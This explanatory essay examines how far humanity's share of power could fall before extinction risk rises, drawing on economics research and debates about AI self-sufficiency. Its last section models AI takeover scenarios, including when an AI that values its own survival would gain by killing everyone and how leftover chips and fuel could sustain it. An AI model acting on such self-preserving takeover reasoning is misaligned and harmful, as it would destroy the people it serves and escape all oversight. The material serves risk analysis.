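# How far human power can fall before extinction becomes more likely

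## What a share of power is and what a threshold would mean

Human disempowerment is the loss of humanity's meaningful influence over its own future, whether or not people survive. The term is used mostly in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), to describe a world in which AI systems do most of the work, control much of the wealth and make many of the decisions that people make now. Such a world could come about by force, or peacefully, as firms, governments and individuals hand one task after another to machines that do it better or more cheaply.

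People in that world might be rich or poor, free or unfree, and they might also die out. The chance of extinction may grow as humanity's share of the world's power shrinks, which raises the question of how small that share can get before the danger becomes serious.

The share of power, s, is the fraction of the world's resources or effective control that humans hold. Today people, or organisations that people run, hold nearly everything that anyone holds, so s is close to 1 on most measures. A threshold would be a level of s below which the probability of extinction rises sharply.

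### Disempowerment, takeover and extinction

Extinction means the death of every human being, so a catastrophe that killed seven billion people and left a billion alive would not be extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses this strict definition. It distinguishes extinction from irreversible collapse, in which people survive but permanently lose the capacity for a viable civilisation, and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on in comfort but have no realistic way to regain influence. These outcomes can overlap, but evidence for one is not evidence for another. An argument for extinction has to explain what would kill the last survivors, and the failure of banks or power grids does not explain this, because people live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees.

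In an AI takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power against the wishes of the people they ought to serve. People could become disempowered without a takeover, by delegating so much for so long that they can no longer take power back. A takeover might not lead to extinction, since the AI systems might leave people alive. Extinction could also happen without a takeover, while humans still hold all the power, if a group of people used a fully obedient AI system to build a weapon that kills everyone. The risk of extinction is therefore already above zero at s = 1, and the question is how much a fall in the human share would add to it.

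Having little influence today also differs from losing it for good. Sienicki and Sienicki use one quantity for how much agency people have at a given moment and another for the probability that they avoid losing it permanently. A country under foreign occupation has little say in its affairs but may regain full control in five years. Any claim about s has to specify whether the low share is temporary or lasting.

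### Measures of human power

The measure with the best statistics is the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to human work. *Indicator 10.4.1* (2023), from the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO), defines it as the compensation of employees plus the labour income of the self-employed, as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP). Compensation includes wages, benefits in kind and employers' social contributions, according to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026). The rest is capital income, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, reporting on ILO figures, described as the earnings of those who own assets like land, machines, buildings and patents.

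Labour's share of world GDP fell slightly, from 53.0 per cent in 2015 to 52.6 per cent in 2025, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Reduced inequalities*. That loss is worth $196 a year per worker, adjusted for price differences between countries. The steepest drop came in 2023, at the peak of post-pandemic inflation, and the share rose in Central and Southern Asia. Ordinary economic events can shift this share without changing who runs the world.

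People receive the 52.6 per cent of income that goes to labour and also the other 47.4 per cent, directly or through the companies, funds and governments they run. The labour share therefore does not measure humanity's share of power. If AI systems took over every job and people kept every asset, the labour share would drop to zero, but the human share of income would stay at 100 per cent.

Ownership of capital is therefore a separate measure. Physical control over land, energy and armed force is another, and it can differ from legal ownership, since a person may own a power station but be unable to switch it off. A further measure is whether people can change collective decisions through votes, courts, boards or protest.

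Ownership and control can diverge widely. In a small hypothetical economy, people own all the shares in all the firms, but AI systems do all the work, including management, and also run the power grid and the police. The shareholders meet once a year, cannot follow what the firms are doing, and have no practical way to replace the managers.

| Measure | What it counts | Human share in the example |
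|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Income from human work | 0 |
| Ownership of capital | Legal title to firms, machines and land | 1 |
| Physical control | Who can in practice run or stop the grid, the farms and the police | Near 0 |
| Collective decisions | Who can change what firms and governments do | Near 0 |

These people may be very rich for as long as the dividends arrive. Measured by ownership, humanity holds all the power in this economy, but by the other three measures it holds none or almost none. If the shareholders could dismiss any manager at any time and enforce the dismissal, the human share of decisions would rise towards 1, while the labour share would stay at 0 and ownership at 1. If safety depends on being able to correct the machines, the labour and ownership shares don't measure what matters.

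Some writers expect people to keep political power even as their share of the economy falls. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, describes a future in which AI becomes a growing part of the economy but humans keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. However, people can keep formal power while losing effective power. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could keep delegating until they still have legal authority but no longer have influence, a change that counting votes or statutes would not detect.

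Other proposals reach beyond economics and politics. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture with four components: the human share of cultural production, the share of decisions about which works to promote that have meaningful human oversight, the share of social time people spend with each other rather than with AI systems, and the diversity of AI-made culture relative to a human baseline. The diversity score reaches its maximum of 1 when AI-made culture is at least as varied as human culture used to be, so it could be 1 even when the human share of cultural production is zero. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) draws benchmarks from history, including the share of resources that governments and corporations control compared with individuals. This benchmark is useful partly because it shows that we have to decide whether corporations count as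 human power. Someone who thinks they don't would conclude that humanity gave up a good part of its share long ago.

Two recent pieces of formal work suggest that one number could combine all this, but only after somebody makes contestable choices. One choice is how to add up power across people. Suppose humans hold half of the world's resources. In one case a dictator owns that entire half, and in another eight billion people split it evenly. The plain share is 0.5 in both. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which treats power as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals, would score the second case higher, because it adopts a rule from the study of inequality under which moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total. Its measure must also treat some losses to one person as too great for any gain to another equally powerful person to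 offset.

The other choice is how to compare different kinds of power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies how a single person loses control to an AI adviser. It requires that a measure of power not depend on assumptions about which goals people are likely to have, that it count steering and exclude luck, that its values of zero and one be meaningful, and that it support an index of loss. POWER, a well-known measure from Turner and colleagues, averages how well an agent could do across many possible goals. It fails to exclude luck, since someone who would receive large rewards whatever they did would score high without steering anything. A simple ranking of situations by dominance avoids these faults but leaves many pairs unranked. People with farms and no weapons, for example, are neither clearly above nor clearly below people with weapons and no farms. The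 paper notes that where situations cannot be ranked against each other, the ranking alone cannot support a single index or a theorem about thresholds. This result concerns individuals, not extinction, but a threshold in s faces the same obstacle, because it requires a prior decision about how much one kind of power is worth relative to another.

### Power to and power over

Part of the confusion comes from an older ambiguity in the word "power". *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) borrows a distinction from political philosophy between "power over" and "power to". "Power over" someone is the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do. "Power to" is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, and Bales concentrates on the capacity to build a flourishing life by getting food and shelter, forming relationships and doing things that matter.

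If one party has "power over", another is subject to it. This need not be sinister, since a good basketball coach has power over the team by consent and for the team's benefit. Bales calls such power domination when it is illegitimate. A party can gain "power to" without anyone being subject to it. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients. The common inference that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it therefore fails. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about "power to", and only gains in "power over" have to reduce someone else's power.

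Bales gives two ways AI systems could still harm people by gaining "power to". They might acquire scarce resources, such as land, and leave people without them. Or they might use their new abilities to reshape the world in ways that suit people less well. Bales uses "incapacitation" for the loss of people's capacity to build decent lives, and "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation.

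The paper explicitly links only disenfranchisement to extinction. People who care whether humanity continues currently make many of the important decisions, which is a safeguard. That safeguard would be gone if AI systems that lacked this concern made the decisions instead. Bales presents this as a reason the risk of extinction could rise, but gives no figure and then sets extinction aside.

A share fits awkwardly with this distinction. Shares sum to 1, so every gain for AI systems counts as a human loss, just as with "power over". But staying alive depends on "power to", which humans and AI systems can both gain at once. Bales describes a future in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. The galaxy has more than a hundred billion stars, so humanity's share, measured in stars, would be below one in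 a hundred billion. People might still live as well as anyone ever has. They would be disenfranchised, with no say in most of what happens, but their tiny share would not imply that they were dying.

### Relative and absolute loss

The galaxy case is an extreme example of relative disempowerment, where people hold a smaller share of a growing total. Absolute disempowerment means that they hold less than before. If Y is the total stock of resources and s is people's share, they hold s × Y. Suppose people have all of a total of 100 units, and AI-driven growth then raises the total to 1,000. If people now have 200 units, their share has fallen from 1 to 0.2, but their holdings have doubled. If they have 50, their share has fallen to 0.05 and their holdings have halved. Absolute loss can also occur without relative loss, as when a disaster halves the total and people still own everything that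 remains.

Something similar has happened to workers on a small scale. Between 2004 and 2024, output per hour grew by 58 per cent worldwide and labour income by 53 per cent, according to ILO figures in UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024). Labour's share therefore fell by about 3 per cent of its earlier level (1.53/1.58 ≈ 0.97), even though labour income grew.

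Whether an absolute or a relative loss of power matters depends on how the loss would lead to extinction. People starve when they have too little food, however much their neighbours have. But the outcome of a war or an auction for farmland depends on how much each side has compared with the other. A fixed absolute threshold also becomes a smaller share as the total grows. If survival takes 10 units, the critical share is 10 per cent in a world with 100 units and 1 per cent in a world with 1,000.

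### The risk curve

The risk curve, R(s), is the probability of human extinction given that humans hold share s of power. A complete definition needs a measure of s and a time horizon, since the chance of extinction within ten years is very different from the chance of extinction ever. Three shapes are useful to consider, and the figures given for them here are invented for illustration.

The curve might rise steadily as s falls. In the simplest version, R(s) = a + b(1 − s), where a is the risk when humans hold all the power and b is the most that losing power can add. If a is 1 per cent and b is 20 per cent, every tenth of the world's power that people lose adds two percentage points of risk, whether it is the first tenth or the last, so there is no safe level and no threshold.

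The relation between risk and s might instead be a step, with risk staying at 1 per cent until s falls to some critical value, say 0.1, and then jumping to 21 per cent. Humanity could give up almost nine tenths of its power without raising the risk, but the next small loss would raise it by 20 percentage points. This is what people usually mean by a threshold. In practice the step would have a slope, and whether to call it a threshold would depend on how steep it was.

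The curve might also be flat, because something other than s decides the outcome. The obvious candidate is alignment, the degree to which an AI system's goals include what humans want. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* comes close to this position. It argues that once AI systems are far stronger than humanity, keeping humanity alive takes only a small fraction of their resources. The argument depends on the AI systems caring at least enough to save humanity when doing so takes so little. People with a tiny share of power would then survive, but they would have no such protection from AI systems that cared less than that. On this view, the height of the curve depends on alignment, and going from a small share to a smaller one changes the risk of extinction little.

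Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* takes the opposite view of the low end. He considers a world in which developers have solved alignment to the individual user, and people voluntarily grant AI systems more and more power until those systems control the future and a growing share of real resources. He thinks humans are unlikely to survive that for long. On his view, R is high when s is small, but this doesn't establish whether R rises steadily or in a step. The two essays also differ about what alignment covers. AI that does what each user asks may still, in aggregate, act without regard for humanity as a whole.

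### Why the same share can carry different risks

Even an exact value of s leaves out a good deal of information, because humans could reach the same share in several ways. People might give power away, AI-run industries might grow faster than human ones while leaving human holdings untouched, or AI systems might seize what people have. A world where humans hold a tenth of all resources after fast growth may be rich and calm. But if humans hold a tenth because AI systems took the rest, those systems have already shown that they are able and willing to override people, and there is less reason to expect them to stop.

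A single curve averages over these histories. For each route r, the risk has its own value R(s, r), and

R(s) = Σ P(r | s) × R(s, r),

where P(r | s) is the probability that the world came to share s by route r. Suppose that at s = 0.1 the risk is 40 per cent after a seizure and 1 per cent after a gift or after growth. If one in ten of the worlds at that share got there by seizure, R(0.1) is 4.9 per cent. If half of them did, it is 20.5 per cent. The share is identical in both calculations and the risk differs by a factor of four. Mowshowitz would dispute the 1 per cent for gifts, which is a reasonable thing to dispute, but the argument would then be about the route.

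A falling share may be a symptom of danger rather than its cause. Suppose that half of all possible futures contain hostile AI systems and half contain friendly ones. Hostile systems push humans down to a small share in 80 per cent of cases, and friendly systems do so in 20 per cent, through growth. Hostile systems cause extinction in a fifth of cases, whatever share people hold, and friendly systems never do. Extinction then occurs in 16 per cent of the futures with a small human share and 4 per cent of those with a large one. The share has no effect on extinction in this example, even though the difference looks like strong evidence that it does. A law that guaranteed people half of all resources would therefore not reduce the risk.

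The error can also run the other way. People might hand the most power to the AI systems that most deserve trust. Small human shares would then correlate with low risk, even if each loss of power did some harm. A correlation is enough to judge how worried to be on learning that s has fallen, but to judge whether keeping s higher would make anyone safer, we need to know the causal mechanism.

### The missing percentage

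As of late 2026, researchers have not established a percentage of human power below which extinction becomes more likely. Those who come closest mostly disclaim the idea. Sienicki and Sienicki score human agency from 0 to 1 but say the interval is "not a calibrated scale or a universal threshold". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still lists the search for tipping points, past which human influence is critically compromised, as a research priority. It takes this priority from Jan Kulveit and coauthors, who argued in 2025 that lost influence can lead to further losses. It adds that gradual disempowerment still lacks a clear formal definition for military AI. Even if the search succeeded, it would find thresholds for influence, and researchers would still have to connect those thresholds to extinction.

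Numerical cut-offs exist for outcomes milder than extinction. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) uses a ratio to measure how much the performance of a human working with an AI system depends on the AI, and labels the pair AI-dominated when the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.0. The paper calls its bands heuristic and applies them to a simulation in which the AI's quality is a fixed number. In the AI-dominated band, the person contributes little to the task, but humans could reach that point in every task without anyone dying as a result.

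## The resources people need to survive as the economy grows

Having only a small share of power could kill people most directly by leaving them without enough food, water, fuel and shelter. The amount of these a person needs to survive doesn't depend on the size of the economy, so the share of world output needed to keep everyone alive falls as output grows, unless the prices of necessities rise just as fast.

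### The subsistence share

The subsistence share, s*, is the fraction of total output that would just keep everyone alive:

s* = N × c × p / Y

N is the number of people, c is the cost of one person's necessities for a year at today's prices, p is the price of those necessities relative to other goods (1 today), and Y is total output. The human share to compare with the result is the share of output people can spend, whether they receive it as wages, dividends or benefits.

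The World Bank's extreme poverty line is $3.00 a day, or $1,095 a year, in 2021 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. For 8.2 billion people, that comes to about $9 trillion a year, or roughly 5 per cent of world output, which is about $175 trillion in the same units. In an economy 100 times larger, it would be 0.05 per cent at today's prices. If food, land and energy also became 100 times more expensive relative to everything else, it would be 5 per cent again.

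*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models bargaining between people and AI systems and includes a similar threshold. If AI makes each unit of resources ten times as productive in human hands, people in this model need only a tenth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. This threshold is for maintaining present welfare, which for most people is far above survival level.

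The 5 per cent figure is rough. Hundreds of millions of people live on less than $3 a day, so that line is above the biological minimum. The figure also assumes that people divide their share of output equally. Suppose people hold 10 per cent of output, twice what they need, but the richest tenth of them take nine tenths of that share. Everyone else must live on 1 per cent of output when they need 4.5 per cent.

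Falling below s* would not by itself mean extinction. If people can spend a share s of output, the number who can live at the poverty line is s × Y / (c × p). Half the subsistence share would support about 4 billion people. A group of 10,000 would need about $11 million a year, or 0.000006 per cent of today's output. That share is nearly a million times smaller than the subsistence share, which is the threshold for mass death. Poverty alone would cause extinction only if it wiped out every group, including people who grow their own food and buy almost nothing.

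### Why necessities might become dearer

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform every task humans can. In one version, machines can make more machines, but production also needs an input in fixed supply, which could be land, minerals or sunlight. The owners of this input always receive the same fraction of output. If the input is land and output rises 100-fold, the rent on each hectare must also rise 100-fold. If necessities consisted only of land, their price would rise as fast as output, and s* would never fall.

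Food production also needs machinery, fertiliser and labour, which could get cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that land makes up a fifth of the cost of the basket and the other inputs stay at their present price. If growers can easily replace land with other inputs, for instance by building greenhouses, a 100-fold rise in rents multiplies the cost of the basket by about 2.5 (100 to the power 0.2). If every tonne of food still needs as much land as it does now, the same rise multiplies the cost by about 21 (0.8 + 0.2 × 100).

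| Total output (today = 1) | Price of necessities (today = 1) | Subsistence share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.13% |
| 100 | 21 | 1% |
| 100 | 100 | 5% |

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income and that this share has been rather flat. This is somewhat reassuring, but resource prices can rise even when the share is flat. If payments to landowners grow as fast as output and the amount of land stays fixed, the price of each hectare rises as fast as output. In the past, people softened this effect by finding new deposits, clearing new fields and getting more from each hectare. With AI, that could plausibly continue for some time.

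### Wages and the cost of a machine

Most people pay for necessities out of wages, their own or a relative's. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out where wages settle once computers can do every kind of work and computing power (compute) is plentiful. No employer will pay a worker more than the cost of the compute needed to do the same work. The wage stays above zero because hiring the worker frees compute for other uses. For work that people and machines both do, the wage equals the amount of compute that would replace the worker multiplied by what a unit of compute adds to output.

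Total wages are then capped while compute keeps growing, so labour's share of income tends to zero. Restrepo puts the human brain at up to 10^18 operations per second and the world's eventual computing capacity at up to 10^54. Eight billion brains would amount to less than one part in 10^26 of that capacity, and labour's share would be no larger. Restrepo argues that total wages in this model would still be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce.

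Korinek and Suh reach a gloomier result. In their model, once automation is complete, a worker earns the same as the unit of capital that could take over the job. With their parameter values, the wage falls by nearly two thirds, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5. In their fastest scenario, where full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three years.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Korinek and Suh's model, 0.5 is also the wage that workers would earn if machines could do nothing. Restrepo's guarantee likewise compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute. Today's workers earn more than they would without machines, because existing machines make their labour more productive, so their wages could fall a long way before reaching any such floor. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise this objection in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo,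 arguing that a move from today's partial automation to full automation might not benefit workers.

Scarce land or energy would remove even this floor. Restrepo concedes that the argument "breaks down" if production needs other finite resources, since people in the zone without AI would have to bid against the AI economy for them. In Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed input, wages keep falling as capital accumulates and end at 0.14, a tenth of the starting wage in their main model.

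Labour receives 52.6 per cent of world output, or about $11,000 a year for each person alive, which is ten times the extreme poverty line. At unchanged prices, average labour income would have to fall by about 90 per cent to reach that line, although the poorest workers would fall below it much sooner. Wages fall by about this much in Korinek and Suh's worst case, but the match is partly a coincidence, because they did not fit their model to the world economy or include a subsistence level. Nearer-term projections are much milder. In the most extreme scenario for 2030 in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI, and wages in other occupations grow faster than they otherwise would.

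No economic law keeps wages above the level people need to survive. Barnett (2025) explains in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* how full automation might push wages below that level. In AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek makes the general point that trade theory predicts people and machines can both gain from exchange, but not that people will gain enough to live on.

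### Smith's case for well-paid work

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues that people need not become unemployable once AI is better at everything. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do what it does best relative to the other things it could do. For example, a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from investing.

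Smith applies this to compute with invented figures. Suppose a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the compute as a doctor gives up $1,000, so the human gets the job despite producing a fifth as much. Compute is always finite, so there will always be some work that isn't worth using it for. A society that AI had made very rich might also pay people very well for that work.

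Smith and Restrepo disagree about how the value of compute changes as it becomes abundant. Smith expects the value of its best alternative use to rise without limit as society gets richer, which would pull human wages up. In Restrepo's model, each extra unit of compute eventually adds a constant amount to output, so wages stop growing. Restrepo also rejects the inference that people and AI must each specialise. A very large trading partner produces both goods and sets their relative price, which in this case caps what people can earn. Smith's argument gives a good reason to expect that people will still have work, but a weaker reason to expect high pay.

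Smith's argument also requires that AI be limited by a resource people don't need, such as compute. Smith's 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* explains that if producers can turn more energy into more compute, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until most people could not afford fuel or even food. Smith accepts that it could then "make economic sense to starve human beings" to produce more AI. Something similar happened to horses, which were still good at pulling things when cars arrived, but the urban land and human effort they took up had become worth more in other uses.

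People have also starved partly because of markets. Smith cites the growing of cash crops in India in the late 1800s, which scholars think worsened a famine that killed millions. Markets directed local resources to richer buyers far away.

Smith has two reasons to doubt that this will happen on a large scale. One is that governments would probably restrict or tax AI before they let their populations starve. The other is that the main obstacle to making compute is the cost of chip factories, not energy. That cost doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little, and people don't need a chip factory's equipment to survive. This bottleneck may not last, however, since an economy with enough capable robots could build chip factories much more cheaply. In a preface added in 2026, Smith puts more weight on the danger and favours some legal limit on data centres, so that AI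 never takes too much of the land and energy people need.

### Food and data centres in physical units

Data centres still use far less energy than people eat. A person eats about 2,300 kilocalories a day, or 2.7 kilowatt-hours, which comes to about 8,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year for everyone alive. Data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, or 6 per cent of that amount, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures reported by the trade outlet Enlit World in April 2026. The IEA projects about 1,000 TWh by 2030 under governments' stated policies, or 12 per cent. If use then kept doubling every five years, which the IEA does not forecast, it would overtake the energy in human food around 2045.

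The comparison understates what people need, because crops turn very little of the sunlight they receive into food. The world's cropland, about 1.6 billion hectares, receives roughly 24 million TWh of sunlight each year, some 3,000 times the 8,000 TWh that people eat. Farmers use part of this land for animal feed, fibre and fuel, so bare survival would take less land and sunlight, but still far more than the 8,000 TWh figure implies.

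Machines can get much more energy from land than people can. An average hectare of cropland feeds about five people, whose food contains about 5 megawatt-hours of energy a year in total. Solar panels on the same hectare might generate 500 megawatt-hours a year, or a steady 11 kilowatts for each person the hectare used to feed.

This suggests that if land were the only scarce input, wages would fall below subsistence once a machine could replace a worker while drawing less than about 11 kilowatts. Land rent would set both the price of food and the cost of running the machine, and the machine would need less land than the worker's food does. The worker's wage could not exceed the cost of the machine, so it would be too low to buy the food. Cheaper land would not help, because the wage and the price of food would fall together. In practice, chips, panels and robots also cost money, which raises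 the wage people can earn. But engineers can keep lowering the energy a machine needs for a task, and they can do little to reduce the calories a person needs.

None of this is close to happening on the timescale of current policy. Solar farms that generated the IEA's 1,000 TWh would cover about 2 million hectares, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the world's cropland, and developers could build them in deserts. Data centres would have to use about 800 times as much electricity before their solar farms covered an area equal to all cropland. But Korinek and Suh's simulated AGI economy grows by 18 per cent a year, and if data centres' electricity use grew that fast, it would reach that level in about 40 years.

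Growiec and colleagues describe how the competition might turn into conflict. In one of their scenarios, AI systems gain control of their own earnings and build up their own capital. A fast-growing AI economy then operates beside a relatively stagnant human one, and the human share of capital tends to zero even though the AI systems respect human property. But both economies share a finite planet, and they may fight over energy, land or minerals. The AI systems might then disregard human property rights, seize all physical capital and set human incomes as they chose, possibly at zero. In a footnote, Growiec and colleagues exempt an AI economy that operates entirely in space.

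People could starve on either path. If the AI systems keep to the rules and outbid people for land, the price p rises and the subsistence share rises with it. If they seize the land, people's survival depends on how much the systems choose to leave them, regardless of prices.

### Income from capital and transfers

People with another source of income would not starve if wages fell below subsistence. In *Life after work*, an essay published by the AI start-up Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation may push wages that low, but still expect most people to become much better off because they also earn income from investments and other sources. Children and pensioners already live mostly on income they do not earn by working.

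The objection is right that everyone's survival would be affordable. If necessities kept their present price in an economy 100 times larger, a tax of 0.05 per cent of output would pay for them. Even if their price rose as fast as output, they would cost about 5 per cent of output, less than many rich countries now spend on public pensions. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, finds that under plausible conditions governments could compensate people who lose from automation through taxes that do not distort the economy.

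If scarcity drove up rents and so made food expensive, a government could still keep everyone fed by taxing those rents and dividing the proceeds equally. In Korinek and Suh's illustration, rents on the fixed input are 10 per cent of output, about twice the share needed for subsistence today. Restrepo similarly argues that even if wages fell, wages and land rents together would rise, and that people own the land. But a worker who owns no land, in a country that does not tax it, would gain nothing from higher rents.

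If capital ownership stayed as it is now, most people's income from it would be too small to live on. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite estimates of 0.75 for wealth in the United States and over 0.9 for ownership of listed shares. Countries that own little AI or capital would be in a worse position. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality within such a country would be the same whether the profits went to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems. The country would have to rely on what it could still tax or on foreign aid.

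Growiec and colleagues survey ways to spread the income more widely. A universal basic income pays everyone a regular sum, and universal basic capital gives everyone an unsellable stake in the capital stock. A payment fixed in money terms would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy. To keep people alive, the payment has to keep up with the price of necessities. If everyone had an equal claim on 5 per cent of world output, their payments would keep up as long as that price rose no faster than output.

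These schemes have practical weaknesses. No country has yet adopted a permanent basic income. Owners can move capital, but not land, abroad to escape tax. Growiec and colleagues assume throughout their policy analysis that people have avoided an AI takeover, so their survey is not evidence that transfers would continue after one. Even if transfers are cheap, whether owners and taxpayers could enforce their claims once they had become weak depends on property rights and bargaining.

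Money is also useful only while someone sells what people need. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, jesswhittles draws on work by Jan Kulveit and coauthors to describe an economy so devoted to AI activities that it stops maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that keep people alive. If people's spending shrank to a tiny fraction of total demand, producers might convert farms, waterworks and fertiliser plants to other uses, and a basic income would then buy very little. People who jointly owned enough farmland, water and power generation, and could keep them running, could be safer than people with a larger income from shares in AI companies.

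## When AI no longer needs people

Today's AI systems depend on an economy that people operate. If everyone died tomorrow, power stations would stop, data centres would soon shut down and nobody would make new chips. An AI system whose goals require it to keep running therefore has a reason to keep some people alive, however little they own or earn. That reason would disappear once AI could maintain and reproduce itself without human help. Extinction may become more likely past that threshold, and people's share of income or property does not measure how close the threshold is.

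### What AI would have to do alone

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed defining self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Even a very capable AI might not survive without people if they still built and repaired the power stations and there were too few robots to take over. Cotra doubts that this dependence would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers would hurry to automate whatever they could.

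An AI population would need constant repairs just to keep running. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips, and eventually replace both. The population might grow for a while by fitting more copies onto the same hardware. After that, it would need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power sources. As the easiest materials and energy sources ran out, it would have to find others. It would also have to deal with the heat and pollution from its own industry and prepare for rare dangers like geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects all this to require science far beyond what people know now.

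AI is nowhere near the point of no longer needing people. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the US government's view that AI needs more electricians and cooling technicians to build, run and maintain its infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts people among the main constraints on AI's expansion, alongside power and parts. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee agreed when the two debated the subject in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

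### Why killing everyone early would be suicidal

The research group AI Impacts sets out the argument that an AI system which killed everyone today would probably cause its own end. The specialised chips that run AI last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Each step depends on a few key firms, and much of the knowledge is held by engineers who learned it on the job. If the AI killed those engineers and the people who run the power grid, it would lose what keeps it running and fail to achieve any long-term goals it had.

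A very capable AI might learn the missing skills afterwards. AI Impacts replies that it would be risking its whole future on untested skills. It could test them first, but people would notice an AI running its own chip plant much more easily than one hiding its goals.

This reply misses that an AI could kill everyone before it was self-sufficient, as long as it became so before its supplies ran out. Most demand for electricity would end when people died, and the AI could use whatever fuel, spare parts and working chips they left behind. If it could restart chip production in three years and keep the power on until then, chips that last five years would be enough. A reader's comment on the AI Impacts post similarly complains that the post overlooks obvious ways an AI could soften these problems.

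Waiting could also be dangerous for the AI, since people might shut it down or build a rival. Suppose it gives itself a 30 per cent chance of rebuilding after killing everyone and a 20 per cent chance of surviving if it leaves people in charge. If it cares only about survival, it would do better to kill everyone. If its chance of surviving alongside people were 90 per cent, it would do much better to wait. How well being needed protects people therefore depends partly on how threatened the AI is, and that protection could fail some time before the AI is fully self-sufficient.

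### Five years, ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. On this forecast, if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably survive and grow for centuries. Cotra put the probability of self-sufficient AI by the end of 2026 at only 2.5 per cent. In Cotra's view, it would most likely arrive that early through a sudden jump in AI's intelligence, after which AI would work out how to run industry with the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots then in production, or with other existing machines.

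Lee puts the chance within 20 years below 10 per cent. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Much of the disagreement is about robots. Lee considers the human hand far better than any robot's at tasks that need touch, such as picking something up without crushing it. He adds that a robot isn't economical if it goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor, whereas a human body can work for decades. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots in use. He points to Starship's delivery robots, which already worked well on pavements six years ago but are still not everywhere. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives a longer example from driverless cars. He first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway in 1987, and the driverless taxi company Waymo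 now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles.

Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than hardware does. If so, better AI would quickly make existing robots more useful. AI might also bypass robots by designing tiny self-replicating machines that work somewhat like living cells. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably figure something out, but thinks this could take decades.

Lee next points to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people don't write down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI systems on these jobs because automating them is profitable, and that more intelligent systems will be able to relearn a job by reading and by trial and error.

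The first answer depends on incentives to automate, which Lee also questions. He argues that chip plants have probably automated most of their routine work already, and that replacing the remaining staff would save salaries but might not produce many more chips. Across the economy, he expects it to be cheapest for a machine to do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and a person to do the rest. Cotra responds that AI companies want far more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, which creates strong pressure to build and automate new plants.

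Lee's argument about incentives seems strongest for scattered jobs like climbing telephone poles or fixing equipment at a remote mine, where automating the last 1 per cent would save a firm very little. But the argument is about profit-seeking firms, and an AI that wanted independence would have a reason to automate those jobs even at a financial loss.

### What the robot figures show

Cotra and Lee largely agree about what to watch. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoid robots made each year and progress in general-purpose robot software. She would also like a map of the whole AI supply chain showing how many people it still needs. Lee would watch the number, abilities, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. If only specialised robots improved, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential. But a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even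 mediocre ones, would suggest to him that he was wrong.

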